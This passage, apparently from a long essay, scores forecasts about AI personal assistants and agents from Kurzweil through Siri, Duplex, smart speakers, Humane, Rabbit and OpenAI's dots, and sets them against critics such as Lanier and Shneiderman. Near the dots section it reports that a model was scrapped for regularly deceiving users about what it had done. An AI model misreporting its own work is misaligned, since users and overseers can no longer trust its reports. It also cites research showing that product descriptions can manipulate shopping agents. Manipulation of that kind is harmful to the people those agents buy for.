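The bold version of the forecast is in Kurzweil's original wording, which he reprinted in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) when he graded his own predictions. He predicted that by 2009, intelligent assistants with speech recognition and animated personalities would routinely find information, answer questions and conduct transactions, and would be a primary interface to information services. He also named the two personalities that would be the public's favorites, a Harvard Square waitress named Maggie and a New Orleans stripper named Michelle.

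The careful version, which the blog Rad Geek People's Daily quotes, describes spoken interfaces that are everywhere and handle routine purchases and inquiries well, but "tend to be narrowly focused" on specific types of tasks. Except for the animated face these interfaces often have, the description fits the voice assistants of the 2010s well.

Kurzweil rated the bold version of his forecast "partially correct". He acknowledged that no single assistant yet combined all the elements and said Siri came closest. Siri had reached the App Store in February 2010, a few weeks after his deadline, and could already help with a dinner reservation. His grade seems fair for the forecast as a whole, but some parts turned out much better than others. The capability arrived almost on time. Assistants became a main way to find information only around 2025, if chatbots count. They still do not routinely conduct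 transactions, and Maggie was never put to use.

He graded other forecasts more generously. He had predicted that at least half of all transactions would take place online by 2009, and he marked this correct largely because banks and traders exchange trillions of dollars electronically every day. A reader in 1999 might well have taken "transactions" to mean shopping, and only about 4% of American retail sales took place online in 2009.

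Of all 147 predictions for 2009, Kurzweil rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong. In an earlier self-assessment of the same book, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he counted 108 predictions and rated 89 entirely correct. The share he rated entirely correct was 82% in the earlier count and 78% in the later one, so it depends partly on how he divided up the text. An outside assessment mentioned in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* was harsher, finding his forecasts for 2009 about evenly split between right and wrong.

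Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 did worse. In a test described on Slashdot, 34 volunteers judged 105 statements and rated 12% true and more than half false. The post *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) rejects his claim that the vast majority of transactions would include a simulated person. That claim is still far from true.

Kurzweil also expected that by 2019 people would talk to computers as they would to a human assistant. indi.ca's *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong* marks this wrong too, but concedes that ChatGPT comes close to natural conversation. OpenAI released a much more fluent spoken version in 2024. The forecast was therefore wrong for 2019, but it was five years late over a span of twenty. That is a lag ratio of 1.25, which is better than almost anyone else's in the table.

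### From CALO to Siri

In 2003 DARPA began funding an assistant called CALO, short for Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes. SRI International, a research institute in California, led about 300 researchers from universities and companies. The project cost roughly $150 million over five years. CALO was supposed to sort an office worker's email, schedule meetings, prepare documents and keep track of tasks, and to get better at all of this through experience.

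In *Proactivity in an Intentionally Helpful Personal Assistive Agent*, SRI researchers Myers and Yorke-Smith (2007) described a further aim for assistants of this kind. The agent would anticipate its user's needs, opportunities and problems and deal with them on its own initiative. The table omits these goals because they were not forecasts.

SRI set up Siri as a separate company in 2007. The app grew out of CALO but did a different job, though people often describe it as the project's success. It waited for a spoken or typed request, worked out which kind of service the user needed, and passed the details to a partner such as OpenTable for a restaurant or Taxi Magic for a cab. This was useful and simple enough for a phone, but it required very little of the machine learning that DARPA had funded and did not include running an office.

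When Apple built Siri into the iPhone in 2011, it left out some of the independent app's features. One of them, restaurant booking through OpenTable, returned in 2012. Assistants that notice a problem and act before anyone asks were still mostly missing in late 2026.

### The year of the bots

In the spring of 2016 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that bots were the new apps. He predicted that people would message a program in ordinary language instead of opening a different app for each job. Two weeks later Facebook let companies put bots into its Messenger service, and Mark Zuckerberg showed how to order flowers from one without calling a shop.

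Developers believed it, and within a year they had built about 100,000 bots for Messenger. But in February 2017 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the bots could handle only about 30% of requests without a person's help. Users did not give up their apps, either. People downloaded 194 billion apps in 2018, about 35% more than in 2016, according to the analytics firm App Annie. Neither Nadella nor Zuckerberg had set a date, so their claims have no ratio.

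In October 2015 Gartner forecast that by 2020 "smart agents" would facilitate 40% of mobile interactions and a "postapp era" would begin to dominate. A year later it predicted that by 2020 the average person would have more conversations with bots than with their spouse, and that 30% of web browsing sessions would take place without a screen.

Gartner's forecast comparing conversations with bots and with spouses is almost impossible to check, because nobody counts either kind. Gartner also argued that people would increasingly talk to bots without knowing it, which would make those conversations even harder to count. The forecast has still not come true on any ordinary reading, because only about a quarter of American adults use a chatbot every day.

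Screenless browsing has no agreed measure either, but a related forecast shows how easily such numbers change as people repeat them. In 2014 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said that within five years at least half of all searches would use images or speech. Marketers soon claimed that half of all searches would be by voice by 2020. They dropped the images, moved the date and often misattributed the figure to comScore, an American research firm, so the later version shouldn't be scored as Ng's forecast.

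The Gartner forecast of October 2014 is the most useful of the four because it included some arithmetic. By the end of 2016, phone assistants would make more than $2 billion of online purchases a year entirely on their own. Gartner got there by assuming that about 2.5% of mobile users would trust an assistant with $50 a year:

$2 billion ÷ $50 = 40 million people

This modest-sounding forecast failed because in 2016 no widely available phone assistant could choose a product and pay for it without its owner. Gartner had estimated how many people would trust such a service before one existed. It also expected assistants to be filling in names, addresses and card numbers by the end of 2015. Web browsers already did that, but this did nothing to make people more willing to hand over the purchase itself.

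### People behind the assistant

Facebook did offer an assistant that could buy things, called M, which it launched inside Messenger in August 2015 for a small group of users in California. David Marcus, who ran Messenger, said that unlike other assistants on the market, M could buy gifts and have them delivered, book restaurants and make travel arrangements. The software suggested answers and handled some requests, while employees checked its work and did whatever it could not do, including phoning businesses.

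This made M very capable and very expensive. Facebook hoped the software would learn from the employees and gradually take over. According to The Verge, a source familiar with the project estimated that M never automated more than 30% of requests. Facebook closed M in January 2018, after no more than about 10,000 people had been able to use it. M was a good demonstration of what people would ask an assistant to do, but weak evidence that software could do it. A scorer who dated automated shopping from M's launch would be a decade too early.

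Google was more cautious with Duplex. In May 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of the program phoning a hair salon and a restaurant. It said "um" and paused like a person, and the people who answered seemed not to notice they were talking to a machine. Google promised to start testing the system that summer, and it did. In November it began offering restaurant bookings to some Pixel phone owners.

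People helped here too. In May 2019 Google told the New York Times that a human caller started about a quarter of the calls, and that a person had to step in during about 15% of the calls that the machine started. The share that ran without human help was therefore:

0.75 × 0.85 ≈ 64%

Duplex did far better than M, but its job was much easier. The purpose of each call was set in advance, and restaurants ask mostly predictable questions about the date, the time and the number of guests. Google tried to extend the idea with a version that filled in forms on websites, for example to rent a car or buy cinema tickets, but shut it down in late 2022. Duplex succeeded at one narrow errand, and the people who saw the recordings as proof that assistants would soon handle errands in general were wrong.

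### What people asked their speakers to do

Smart speakers such as Amazon's Echo, which people operate entirely by voice, offer the best chance to compare a forecast of users with a forecast of use. In February 2018 OC&C predicted that shoppers in the United States and Britain, who were then spending about $2 billion a year by voice, would spend $40 billion in 2022. That meant growth of:

(40 ÷ 2)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 111% a year

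OC&C forecast slightly faster growth than Ovum had for agent software in the 1990s. It reasoned that smart speakers would spread from 13% of American homes to 55% by 2022.

The first half of the argument was too optimistic but not absurd. Edison Research surveys found that about one American adult in six had a smart speaker by the end of 2017, and about 35% in 2022. The share of homes may have differed somewhat, since several people can share a speaker. Smart speakers passed the threshold for common use within about three years of the Echo's launch and the threshold for general use by about 2021, a pace very few products match.

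Voice shopping did not follow. In August 2018 The Information reported, citing people who had seen Amazon's internal figures, that only about 2% of owners of Alexa devices had bought anything by voice so far that year, and that about nine in ten of those buyers had not tried it again. Amazon disputed the figures. In a survey from the same year by Voicebot, a trade publication, about a quarter of smart speaker owners said they had ever bought something by voice. The two figures cover different periods, but that can hardly explain a more than tenfold gap. Some respondents may have counted adding items to a shopping list as buying them.

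By 2021, even other forecasters had lowered their expectations. That year Juniper Research put worldwide purchases through voice assistants at $4.6 billion, less than an eighth of what OC&C had forecast for two countries in 2022. OC&C's ownership forecast was within a factor of two, but its spending forecast was probably off by a factor of eight or more.

Internal Amazon documents described by Bloomberg in December 2021 showed that most people used Alexa devices for three things: playing music, setting timers while cooking and turning on the lights. Within three hours, new owners had discovered half of the features they would ever use. In some years, 15% to 25% of new users had stopped using Alexa by their second week.

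Amazon had sold many of its Alexa devices at or below cost, expecting to earn the money back when people used them to shop. In November 2022 Business Insider reported that Alexa had at one point received a billion requests a week, mostly trivial ones such as to play a song or give the weather, and that the division responsible for it was on course to lose about $10 billion that year.

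## The forecasts since 2023, scored so far

Nearly all the forecasts about language-model agents that have come due so far had short deadlines, most of them a year or less. Many were companies' promises about their own products. Those should have been more likely to come true on time, because the 1990s forecasts that did so were also about software somebody was already making. Short deadlines inflate lag ratios, so the delay in months is often more informative.

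### An assistant for anyone online

On November 9, 2023, Gates predicted in *AI is about to completely change how you use computers* that within five years people would no longer have to use different apps for different tasks. They would tell a device what they wanted in everyday language, and it would respond personally because it would have a "rich understanding" of their lives. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that agents would also make suggestions before anyone asked. Gates expected anyone online to be able to have such an assistant "in the near future", which sets no firm deadline. He had already written about agents in his 1995 book *The Road Ahead*.

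The five-year forecast runs until November 2028. Gates wrote that people "won't have to" use separate apps, so the forecast is about capability and can come true even if most people keep using them. One reasonable test is whether an ordinary person can hand a common errand, such as booking a trip, to an agent without opening the apps or supervising each step.

After three of the five years, agents can attempt such errands, but not dependably, and several of the best are only for paying subscribers. If the forecast meant that people would stop choosing apps, it is much further from coming true. In June 2026, 8% of American adults used any agent, and that share would have to triple to reach about one in four.

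### Two devices that were supposed to replace apps

On the day Gates published his forecast, a San Francisco startup called Humane announced the AI Pin, which was meant to replace apps much sooner. It was a small computer that clipped to a shirt, answered spoken requests and projected text onto the wearer's palm. It had no apps, because the software would choose a service for each request. It cost $699 plus $24 a month, and Humane promised to ship it in early 2024.

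The first pins reached customers that April, and reviewers found them slow and often wrong. Humane had hoped to sell 100,000 in 2024, but the New York Times reported that it had about 10,000 orders by early April. In February 2025 HP bought most of the company's assets for $116 million, and Humane switched off the pins' online services at the end of that month.

In January 2024 another startup, Rabbit, announced the R1, a $199 handheld device. Rabbit said its "large action model" had learned to operate apps by watching people use them, and its founder, Jesse Lyu, showed the device planning a family trip to London. Deliveries were due to begin around Easter. The R1 reached buyers that spring but worked with only four outside services: Spotify, Uber, DoorDash and the image generator Midjourney. In October Rabbit added an experimental agent that could attempt tasks on any website. The company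 had given itself less than three months from the announcement and took almost nine, a lag ratio of about 3.

Both companies shipped their hardware roughly on time, but that was the easy part, and the software people had bought it for was not ready. The prediction about form has also been wrong so far. Most people who use an agent reach it through a phone or computer they already own.

### Siri, 15 months late

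Apple's June 2024 promise about Siri is unusually easy to check because it came with sample requests. Apple (2024) said that users would be able to ask Siri when their mother's flight was landing, and Siri would find the flight details on the phone and compare them with live flight tracking. Siri would also take hundreds of new actions in and across apps, such as sending Saturday's barbecue photos to a friend, and act on whatever was on the screen, for example by adding an address from a text message to the sender's contact card.

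Apple planned to release a test version of Apple Intelligence, the larger package, that fall. Some features would follow "over the course of the next year", so the Siri upgrades were due by June 2025 at the latest. But customers who later sued argued that Apple had advertised the upgrades as coming with that fall's iPhones and had charged more for the phones as a result, according to The Daily Record's *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (2026).

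In March 2025 Apple said the features would take longer than it had thought and would arrive "in the coming year". It also took down a video advertisement for them, as Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* (2025) reported. That summer Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said the company had a working first version but could not make it reliable enough.

Apple (2026) announced the features again in June 2026 under the name Siri AI. A test version (beta) reached the public on September 14, with personal context, awareness of the screen and actions in apps, according to iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta* (2026). Gizmodo reported that it would work only in English at first. Apple had also said that iPhone and iPad owners in the European Union and everybody in China would have to wait. Apple used models from a competitor, Google's Gemini, in training Siri AI, according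 to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026).

Delivery took 27 months. The lag ratio depends on which promise counts:

| Promise | Due | Lag ratio |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024, as the customers who sued understood it | September 2024, with the iPhone 16 | About 8 |
| June 2024, as Apple's announcement worded it | June 2025 | 2.3 |
| March 2025, if "the coming year" meant twelve months | March 2026 | 1.5 |
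| March 2025, if it meant any time in 2026 | December 2026 | Less than 1 |

The second row is the fairest because it uses Apple's own words and the latest date they allow, though counting a beta as delivery is generous. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, reported that the technology writer David Pogue tried 125 requests and was impressed. Two months later, Stinson (2026), in *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now*, described users whose new Siri failed at simple jobs such as lists and smart home commands, and explained how to switch back to the old one. Persaud (2026), in *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, found the new Siri better than its predecessor but inconsistent.

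Most of Apple's examples in both years involve finding, drafting or sending something. Siri AI can pull a hotel confirmation number out of an old email, but Apple did not promise that it would book the hotel. Even if Apple delivered everything it promised, the harder half of the old forecasts, which involves tasks like booking, would remain unresolved.

Apple agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million to settle a suit over its delays, without admitting fault. Fortune (2026) reports that owners of eligible phones would get $25 for each one, or as much as $95 if few people filed claims. South Korea's National Pension Service, which is leading a separate suit, argues that the delays cost investors billions of dollars.

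### "May" join the workforce

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" for the first time that year and noticeably affect what companies produced. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) reported this as a prediction that agents "will" do so. Altman's word was "may", which no outcome could contradict, but the forecast is worth scoring as a firm prediction because many people read it as one.

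The first half came true for programming. In 2025, companies began giving agents whole software tasks and paying a good deal for the work. In most other jobs, agents had hardly started work by December. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Newport treats the forecast as a failure. One reader, who seems to be a programmer, replied that AI had "genuinely changed" the industry and that almost everything about the job was different from a few years earlier.

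The evidence on output is mixed even for programming. In a randomized trial by the research group METR, experienced open-source developers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. In a later Anthropic survey of its own technical staff, the median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed. The trial measured working time, while the survey relied on impressions, but the staff were using newer tools. Altman's forecast was therefore partly right, and mostly for programmers.

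### The burrito forecast

*AI 2027* made a more modest forecast about personal agents, and it has held up better. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in April 2025. For mid-2025, it predicted advertisements for a "personal assistant" that could order a burrito or add up the month's expenses in a spreadsheet, and that would check with its owner before buying anything. These agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, and would struggle to attract many users.

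The AI Futures Project judged this passage correct in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). ChatGPT agent came out in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia, and few people used it. What agents could do was easy to predict, because OpenAI's Operator had been on sale for ten weeks when the scenario appeared and already asked users to confirm purchases. The forecast of weak demand was riskier, since companies were promising the opposite.

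The group also compared 15 numerical predictions from the scenario with what happened and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace held, each step would take about 1.5 times as long as the scenario allowed (1 ÷ 0.65). The estimate depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, so the group averaged by category to keep them from dominating the result. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Later in 2026, after dropping some expired predictions, the group put progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, a lag ratio of 1.1 to 1.4.

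An earlier check by an outsider, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that everything due by August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. The predicted events took about six months instead of five, a ratio of 1.2. The author warned that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

For 2026, the scenario focuses on software and AI research instead of errands. It compares the leading agent early that year to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". That fits the results of Epoch AI's trials fairly well, since no model met Epoch's standard for employees. The scenario does not include a forecast of how many people would have a personal assistant by the end of 2026, so it can't be scored on adoption for that year.

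### From Operator to dots

OpenAI's promises about agents were mostly about capability, and it kept them quite well. In January 2025 Kevin Weil, then its chief product officer, predicted that 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went from answering questions to doing things in the real world. OpenAI released Operator that month on a separate website, intending to offer it on cheaper plans and build it into ChatGPT. It did both in July with ChatGPT agent and closed the Operator site at the end of August.

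The new agent did not catch on. The Information reported that the agent's weekly users fell from about 4 million at first to under 1 million within months. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users that fall, so roughly one in 800 was using the agent.

OpenAI tried again on September 29, 2026, with an agent called dots. Unlike the earlier products, which stopped when a task was done, a dot keeps working. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, each dot has its own computer in the cloud, connects to more than 4,000 apps and learns its owner's preferences. People can reach it by text message or through ChatGPT. Its tasks include scheduling meetings and arranging travel, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

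Dots are soft, brightly colored cartoon characters, and their owners name them. Pattie Maes expected something like this in the early 1990s but later changed her mind. It is too early to tell whether people will like Dots better than Microsoft's paper clip.

Early users were enthusiastic. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, reported using his dot more and more in the first few days. Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer had his dot decline a radio interview that clashed with his calendar, draft an email to a lawyer and answer a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped with an insurance form by finding the lease and looking things up on city websites. These are office tasks, and both men write about technology for a living, so their experience is weak evidence of what most people would do with an agent at home.

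Only paying customers can use OpenAI's Dots agents. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Altman told reporters to expect a product for billions of people "someday". Because he gave no date, the forecast can't be scored as late. The day before the launch, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. Dots run on the older GPT-6 Astra.

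Meta's competing agent, Muse, is free. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta will pay for it by taking a cut of transactions, so Muse can cover its costs only if people buy things through it. Amazon tried a similar plan with Alexa, and it didn't work.

### Buying inside a chatbot

OpenAI had already tested whether people wanted to shop this way. In September 2025 it introduced Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. OpenAI said more than a million merchants that used Shopify, a company that runs online stores, were "coming soon". The customer still chose the product and confirmed the payment, so this was far from an agent that buys on its own.

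By March 2026 OpenAI had connected only a small number of Shopify's merchants, and it decided to let shops handle payment through their own checkouts. Walmart told Wired that shoppers completed purchases inside ChatGPT at about a third of the rate of those who clicked through to its site. OpenAI's promise of a million merchants had no firm deadline, but it is fair to count it as missed because the company gave up the plan.

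It is too early to score the much larger forecasts about shopping. In late 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated that Americans would spend between $190 billion and $385 billion a year through shopping agents by 2030, while McKinsey expected as much as $1 trillion in American sales. The two firms were probably counting different things, since McKinsey's figure covers revenue that agents "orchestrate", which could include a purchase that an agent only recommended. Unless somebody settles on a definition before 2030, these forecasts may be as hard to score as Ovum's were.

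### Why programmers got their agents first

Coding agents have done much better than personal agents, though forecasters overestimated them on some measures too. *AI 2027* predicted that the best model would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real bugs in software projects, but the best score was 74.5%. Respondents to the AI Digest's forecasting survey predicted 88% by the end of 2025, and the best model reached 81%.

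Forecasts about practical use of coding agents did better. METR estimates the length of the programming jobs agents can complete, measured by how long the jobs take a person. The AI Futures Project found that the length of jobs agents finish 80% of the time was growing at 1.04 times the pace its model had implied in April 2025. But it had also published a graph with an error that made the forecast too steep, and growth was only 0.66 times the pace shown there. By March 2026, agents were completing longer software jobs than some people had forecast in January for the whole year.

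By September 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. Around the same time, ChatGPT agent was losing most of its users. Survey respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, though that revenue comes from far more than coding.

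Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the boldest coding forecast, saying in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That fall he said this had come true for many teams at Anthropic. It had not come true for the software industry as a whole, though Amodei, like Altman, was right about people who worked much as his own staff did.

This success may have misled people about errands. The New Yorker's *Why A.I. Didn’t Transform Our Lives in 2025* traces the talk of a "Year of the A.I. Agent" partly to how good AI tools had become at programming by the end of 2024. Booking a hotel looks easier than writing software, so it was natural to expect agents to manage it soon. But the two tasks differ in several ways that favor the programmer:

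- A coding agent can run the program and its tests, read the error message and try again. A travel agent may not find out that it chose the wrong day until its owner reaches the airport.
- Programmers keep earlier versions of their code and can undo a bad change in seconds, while a nonrefundable ticket can cost hundreds of dollars.
- The code and the tools are usually on one computer, where the agent has permission to use them. An errand runs through other companies' websites, with logins, payment pages and sometimes measures to keep automated visitors out.
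- A successful coding job can save a day's work. Reserving a table takes about two minutes without any help.

Automatic checking probably explains less of coding agents' quick adoption than is often assumed. Research agents such as Gemini Deep Research also found users quickly, although no test can show whether a report is right. With both kinds of agent, the owner can easily throw away a bad result. If that matters most, agents should spread to drafting, sorting and comparing next, and to payments last.

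### Where each forecast stands

Eight of the forecasts in the table had firm deadlines that have passed. By their deadlines, two had come true, three had partly come true and three had not. Counting each partial one as half gives a score of 3.5 out of 8, or 44%. The State of AI Report, an annual review that publicly grades its own predictions for the coming year, scores 57% by the same method, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Eight cases are too few to show that forecasts about agents are worse than other short forecasts about AI.

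| Forecast by | Claim | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Personal assistants on sale, but with few users | Mid-2025 | Met in July 2025 |
| Weil, 2025 | ChatGPT does things as well as answering questions | End of 2025 | Met in July 2025 |
| Altman, 2025 | Agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Partly met, mainly in programming |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Partly met: true of many teams at Anthropic |
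| Rabbit, 2024 | A device that operates apps for its owner | Easter 2024 | Partly met: four services at first, a trial on any website by October 2024 |
| Apple, 2024 | Siri uses personal context and acts in apps | June 2025 | Missed, then met in beta 15 months late |
| Humane, 2023–24 | 100,000 pins sold in 2024 | End of 2024 | Missed: the service closed in February 2025 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | Missed: 74.5% |
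| OpenAI, 2025 | A million Shopify merchants sell inside ChatGPT | "Soon" | Missed: OpenAI changed the plan in March 2026 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Full automation of coding | Early 2027 | Running, and behind the scenario's pace |
| Gates, 2023 | People tell a device what they want instead of choosing apps | November 2028 | Running: possible for some errands, not yet dependable |
| Morgan Stanley, 2025 | Americans spend $190–385 billion a year through agents | 2030 | Running, with no agreed measure |
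| McKinsey, 2025 | Agents orchestrate up to $1 trillion of American sales | 2030 | Running, with no agreed measure |
| Altman, 2026 | An agent for billions of people | "Someday" | Cannot be scored |

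## Predictions that agents would come slowly or not at all

Almost every forecast scored so far came from someone who expected agents soon. The same rules apply to doubters, because caution can look wise when nobody has checked whether it was right. The doubters were right about a good deal in the 1990s, but since 2021 some very careful forecasters have greatly underestimated AI.

Doubters rarely give dates, so the most useful thing to record about a claim that agents won't work soon is how long it stayed true. A cautious forecast with a date gets a lag ratio like any other. If something was expected in eight years and took two, the ratio is 0.25, which is as large an error as a ratio of 4. Scorers also have to separate the claim that agents will fail from the claim that people would be better off without them. The second is a value judgment that evidence can only partly settle.

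Three critics in the 1990s made predictions specific enough to score: Wired writer Steve Steinberg, virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, and Ben Shneiderman, in his 1997 debate with Maes. None set a deadline, so the table gives one verdict for the end of 2021, before ChatGPT, and another for now.

| Claim | End of 2021 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steinberg, 1994: products sold as agents will disappoint customers | Mostly right | Partly right |
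| Lanier, 1995: advertisers will learn to manipulate agents | Right, for search engines | Right |
| Lanier, 1995: agents will make what people see more uniform | Disputed | Disputed |
| Shneiderman, 1997: speech will have niches but no general use | Mostly right | Partly right |
| Shneiderman, 1997: human-like interfaces are not the future | Right | Right about faces, wrong about conversation |
| Shneiderman, 1997: screens will show thousands of items at once | Right for analysts only | Right for analysts only |
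| Shneiderman, 1997: adaptive software will work best out of sight | Right | Partly right |

### A warning about the word

Steinberg put intelligent agents on Wired's "Hype List" in 1994. In the passage preserved in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he called the idea of an agent that takes away tedious work "incredibly seductive" but dangerous to promote. He pointed to the 1980s, when many database companies advertised "natural-language interfaces" and their customers then expected too much. He thought selling a product as an intelligent agent risked far greater disappointment.

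This forecast is about marketing, so it could be right even if the software worked quite well. It was mostly right for the 1990s. AT&T closed PersonaLink after 23 months, and Microsoft Bob lasted about a year, as Etzioni and Weld had also expected. Firefly, a recommendation company that Maes helped found, kept offering recommendations but stopped using the word "agents". In the 1997 debate, Shneiderman said he had looked for agents on Firefly's website and learned only that the company used to be called Agents, Inc. (Shneiderman and Maes).

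None of this proves that the word was to blame. PersonaLink was a private network that opened just as the internet was taking off, and it would probably have closed whatever AT&T had called its message rules. No one measured whether agents disappointed customers more than natural-language databases had.

Steinberg's precedent also stopped holding. ChatGPT, which at first looks like little more than a natural-language interface, attracted users faster than almost any product before it. By 2025 so many software companies were calling their products agents that Gartner (2025) complained of "agent washing", the renaming of older chatbots and automation tools. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents had real ones. The word "agent" was attracting customers again, at least in business, though many of them would presumably be disappointed.

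### People who simplify themselves

In *Agents of Alienation*, Lanier called the idea of agents "both wrong and evil." He objected to agents of every kind and was annoyed by readers who took him to mean that the agents of 1995 were not good enough yet.

He starts by claiming that an agent differs from an ordinary filter only in how its user thinks of it. In his view, people defer more to a program that is supposed to be smart. They begin to think of it as a person, and then of themselves as something like the program. Since the program can represent only certain categories, they start to limit themselves to those without noticing what they have lost. An agent makes this worse because it contains a model of its user, and the user's behavior gradually comes to fit that model. The agent's guesses then improve only because the user has become more predictable.

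Lanier's example was the Newton, Apple's handheld computer. He told readers to watch how its owners contorted themselves to take down simple notes, and how they favored tasks that fitted into a database, such as "Call Mom!" He found the same difficulty in the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. Lanier thought that if the judge began to fail, the test could not show whether the computer had become smarter or the judge had become duller.

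One reply is to let people see and edit the agent's model of them. Lanier had no objection to that, but he thought the program would then stop being an agent, because its user would again be responsible for what it did. He also thought a good interface was much harder to write than an agent. In a shorter statement, he added that programmers like to call a program autonomous because that gives it "the right to be quirky".

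Lanier's argument is hard to refute because any agent that seems clever can count as evidence that its user has become less clever. But his claim that agents exist only in the imagination was much more plausible in 1995, when most of them guessed at people's tastes. Some of what agents do now doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of them. When an agent books a flight, the airline has a reservation whether or not the traveler thinks of the program as a person.

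His practical objections are easier to check. He expected advertising to become the art of controlling agents, by "bribing, hacking, whatever". This came true for search engines within a few years, as site owners filled pages with hidden keywords and a trade grew up around search rankings. It is now coming true for language-model agents. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah and colleagues had AI models shop in a mock online store and found that small changes to a product's description could substantially increase its share of purchases.

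Lanier also predicted that agents would be more alike than people are, and would therefore narrow what people see. A user interested in Balinese ritual would become a user interested in travel, and then part of the audience for a travel game show. The evidence is mixed. Studies of recommendation systems have reached different conclusions on different services. Doshi and Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories, some using ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as somewhat more creative, but those stories also resembled one another more. This fits his prediction, though writing a story is not much like delegating a task to an agent.

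In the 1997 debate, Maes answered another of Lanier's objections, that agents make people dumb. She admitted this was true to some extent. She said that if she never fixed her own car, she would never learn about cars, but she would rather learn about other things and could always call a mechanic. She and Lanier therefore agreed that agents would have some of this effect, but disagreed about how much it mattered.

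### What Shneiderman expected instead

Shneiderman's case for keeping people in control was strongest for aircraft cockpits and nuclear control rooms. In an emergency, operators there tend to switch off an automatic system if they are unsure what it will do, even when it might help. The owner of an unpredictable agent could therefore switch it off when they most needed it.

He also thought agents would miss things that people see at a glance. He showed a display of 4,700 young offenders, plotted by age and by the number of days it took to decide on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and many cases took far longer. The display also had some odd yellow lines, which his team first took for a bug but which turned out to be groups of people brought in on the same day, in one county, on the same drug charge. Nobody would have thought to program an agent to look for that.

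Before the debate, ACM (1997), the computing society behind the conference, summarized his argument that direct manipulation had a two-decade record but was still in its infancy, and that better versions of existing techniques would serve "well into the future". This was a very good forecast. Ten years later the iPhone brought direct manipulation to a touchscreen, and in 2026 most people still make their own bookings by tapping on a screen.

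Shneiderman's more specific forecasts were less reliable. He expected visual displays of 4,000 or more items to replace screens of about 40 icons. His FilmFinder showed 1,500 films as colored dots, arranged by year and popularity, which users narrowed down with sliders. Analysts did adopt such tools, including Spotfire, a commercial product that grew out of the same work. The public got Netflix, which displays a few rows of covers picked by a recommendation system. Maes had a good explanation for the difference. She said Shneiderman worked with trained professionals and well-organized data, while she was concerned with people who used the Web for a couple of hours a week. She added that some evenings people want to be couch potatoes and wait for a suggestion.

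Shneiderman did not believe that speech would be "a generally usable tool". He expected it to have niche uses, for disabled people and for anyone whose hands or eyes were busy. He argued that speaking a command takes up short-term memory that a person needs for the task, while pointing leaves it mostly free. Voice assistants later made spoken commands very common, but much of their use, such as setting a timer while cooking, was of the kind he had expected.

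He was also sure that human-like interfaces were not the future of computing. He was right about cartoon helpers and talking bank machines. His remarks about conversation were accurate when he made them but no longer hold. Three products that let people question a database or spreadsheet in English (Symantec's Q&A, Intellect and Lotus HAL) had all disappeared, and he concluded that natural language had not been a success. Half of American adults now use chatbots. These products had failed because 1980s software was too limited, so their failure was poor evidence about what people would want from a program that understood them.

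His best forecast came when he conceded "half a point" to Maes on adaptive software, which he thought could be useful under the surface if the controls on top stayed predictable. A car's engine constantly adjusts itself, but the driver just steps on the gas. Search rankings, spam filters and recommendations worked this way for the next two decades. Language-model agents fit the description less well because they visibly take steps of their own.

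Shneiderman also thought people want to feel that they, not "some magical agent", did the job. Their reluctance to let agents spend money fits this, but it fits ordinary distrust of unreliable software equally well. If people still refuse to delegate once agents hardly ever make mistakes, Shneiderman will have been right about what they value. The example of programmers suggests that many people will readily give up the feeling of having done the job themselves once the software is good enough.

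### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, who worked on AI at OpenAI and Tesla, is one of those programmers. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel asked him why he expected a "decade of agents" rather than a year of them. Karpathy said the industry was making too many optimistic predictions. He used "agent" to mean something like an employee or an intern, and said nobody was using AI in place of one because the agents "just don't work". He said they lacked intelligence, could not operate a computer well, and forgot what people told them.

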